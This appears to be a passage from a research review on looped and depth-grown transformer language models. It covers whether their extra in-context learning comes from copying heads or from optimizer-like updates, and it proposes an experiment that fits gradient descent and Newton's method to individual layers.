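*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The ordinary model had 36 separate layers. The looped model also ran 36 layers per pass but had only 28 distinct ones, because it used a block of eight twice. The third model was depth-grown, with copied layers that were free to diverge. On GSM8K, the looped model beat the ordinary one at every number of demonstrations, but its lead had almost disappeared by eight. The depth-grown model's lead over the ordinary one widened to about seven points. Looping therefore raised accuracy here without making additional demonstrations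 more useful, while growth raised accuracy and also made additional demonstrations more useful.

*SMELT* (2026) controls the comparison more tightly, matching looped and ordinary models for computation, total weights and memory use. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. Averaged over 16 tasks, they led by 0.9 percentage points without demonstrations and by 1.9 with one, and the gap stayed the same from one to eight demonstrations. On Dyck Languages, a task of closing brackets in the right order, they reached 29.8% with 32 demonstrations, compared with 26.4% for the ordinary models. Three or four loops gave a worse validation loss than two, but the models with more loops had to be narrower to use the same amount of computation, so this does not show that a third loop is useless in itself.

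These controlled comparisons matter because results from better-known looped models are hard to interpret. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that the main results for two of them, Ouro and Huginn, were compared with those of ordinary models trained on different data, so the comparisons don't show how much the loops contributed.

The additional in-context learning may come from copying. Kapl, Maile and colleagues disabled selected heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. When they disabled larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one. In all three models, disabling the heads that carry function vectors reduced performance even more.

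#### What changes on the second pass

*SMELT* also compares the two passes through the looped block, and part of the result resembles von Oswald and colleagues' construction for gradient descent, in which the queries and keys stay the same from step to step and only the values change. In the looped models, queries and keys had a cosine similarity of 0.89–0.93 between passes, while values had only 0.65–0.74. On the second pass, the heads largely attended to the same tokens but took different information from them.

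The update sizes don't fit a converging gradient descent, whose steps get smaller as the error shrinks. On average, the second pass wrote 1.2 to 3.5 times as much into the residual stream as the first, in a similar direction. Momentum can lengthen the second step, but if each pass is one heavy-ball step starting from rest, the second is $1 + \beta - \eta\lambda$ times as long as the first, which is always less than twice. The larger measured ratios exceed that limit. All of these measurements average over everything the model does with ordinary text, so a small optimizer could still be part of a much larger computation.

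For the bracket task, *SMELT* follows a single important head in the largest model. On the first pass, the head attended mostly to the start of the text and to nearby tokens. On the second, it shifted to the answers in the demonstrations. The same weights thus did different jobs on the two passes, and only the second job involved the demonstrations much.

#### Does the state converge?

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for up to 128 loops on GSM8K questions. In Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to loops, each layer in the block quickly approached its own fixed point, so the state went through the same cycle on every loop. Ouro's state kept drifting. Huginn's pattern matched no known ordinary model, but in the other three, one loop went through much the same stages as an entire ordinary model. That makes it hard to regard a loop, or a layer within it, as one plain gradient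 step.

Convergence is weak evidence for an optimizer. Blayney and colleagues observed it in networks with random weights when the original input was added again at every loop and the normalisation was suitable. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that convergence also depends on the training method. They trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64 loops. Perplexity rose by more than 25% if training had sent gradients back through all five loops, but by at most 2% if it had sent them through only the last two.

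How fast an optimizer converges should depend on the demonstrations. For converted Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2 models, Blayney and colleagues calculated that the linear part of the update shrinks differences by about half per loop in the slowest direction. The weights fix that rate, so it is the same for every prompt. Only the nonlinear part could adapt the speed to the curvature of the demonstrations, and it would be straightforward to measure whether it does.

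Huang, Shi and colleagues discuss a way to save memory that could serve as another test. Looped models normally store separate keys and values for every loop, but they can keep only those from the last loop, so that a new token attends to the final state of earlier tokens from its first loop. This hardly changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, while Ouro's collapses. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the demonstrations' final label slots are close to zero, so a query that attended only to those would get an answer near 0 instead of 6. In Zhang and Cao's construction, the change would do no harm because the demonstrations stay the same in every loop. Huginn was tested on questions without demonstrations, so repeating the test with a few-shot prompt could rule out one of the two designs.

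### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to repeat Fu and colleagues' comparison on a model pretrained on text. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have fitted gradient descent, momentum and Newton's method to individual layers of such a model while it solves numerical regression problems in its prompt.

Such an experiment should be feasible. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) shows that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 can do regression from numerical examples written as text, and compares them with standard statistical methods. Other work comes close to the missing test but considers only outputs. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) fits an adjustable smoothing method to the way LLaMA's estimates of a probability distribution change as examples accumulate. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*,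 describe comparing TinyLlama's regression error with one gradient step and with GD++, but they report no result for this comparison. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proves, again by construction, that a transformer can run gradient descent on cross-entropy.

The experiment would need an open model, prompts with pairs of inputs and labels in two or more dimensions, and a trained readout at every layer. The prompts should vary in condition number but not in the size of the labels. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the learning rate is 0.9. Plain gradient descent removes 90% of the error in the first direction in one step but needs 25 steps in the second. Newton's method, starting from the same first step, needs five iterations. Queries along each direction would show how many more layers the model needs for the second direction than for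 the first, and a difference this large should be visible even if the model's arithmetic is crude. A method that copies from similar demonstrations should not show this pattern.

The reference algorithms would have to follow the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones. The comparison should also include nearest-neighbour methods, a direct formula such as ridge regression, and an untrained model with the same readouts. Otherwise, an optimizer might fit best only because the other candidates were poor.

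A matching curve would only be a correlation, so the next step would be to look for the residuals at the demonstrations' label tokens and change one. In the running example, the residuals before the third layer are 0.5 and 1. Raising the second to 1.5 should make that layer add 0.35 to the weight instead of 0.25, and so raise the prediction for the query by an extra 0.3. Later layers should also respond to the altered residual. If the model has already retrieved its answer, or if its layers contribute to the prediction independently, the change should have no such effect.
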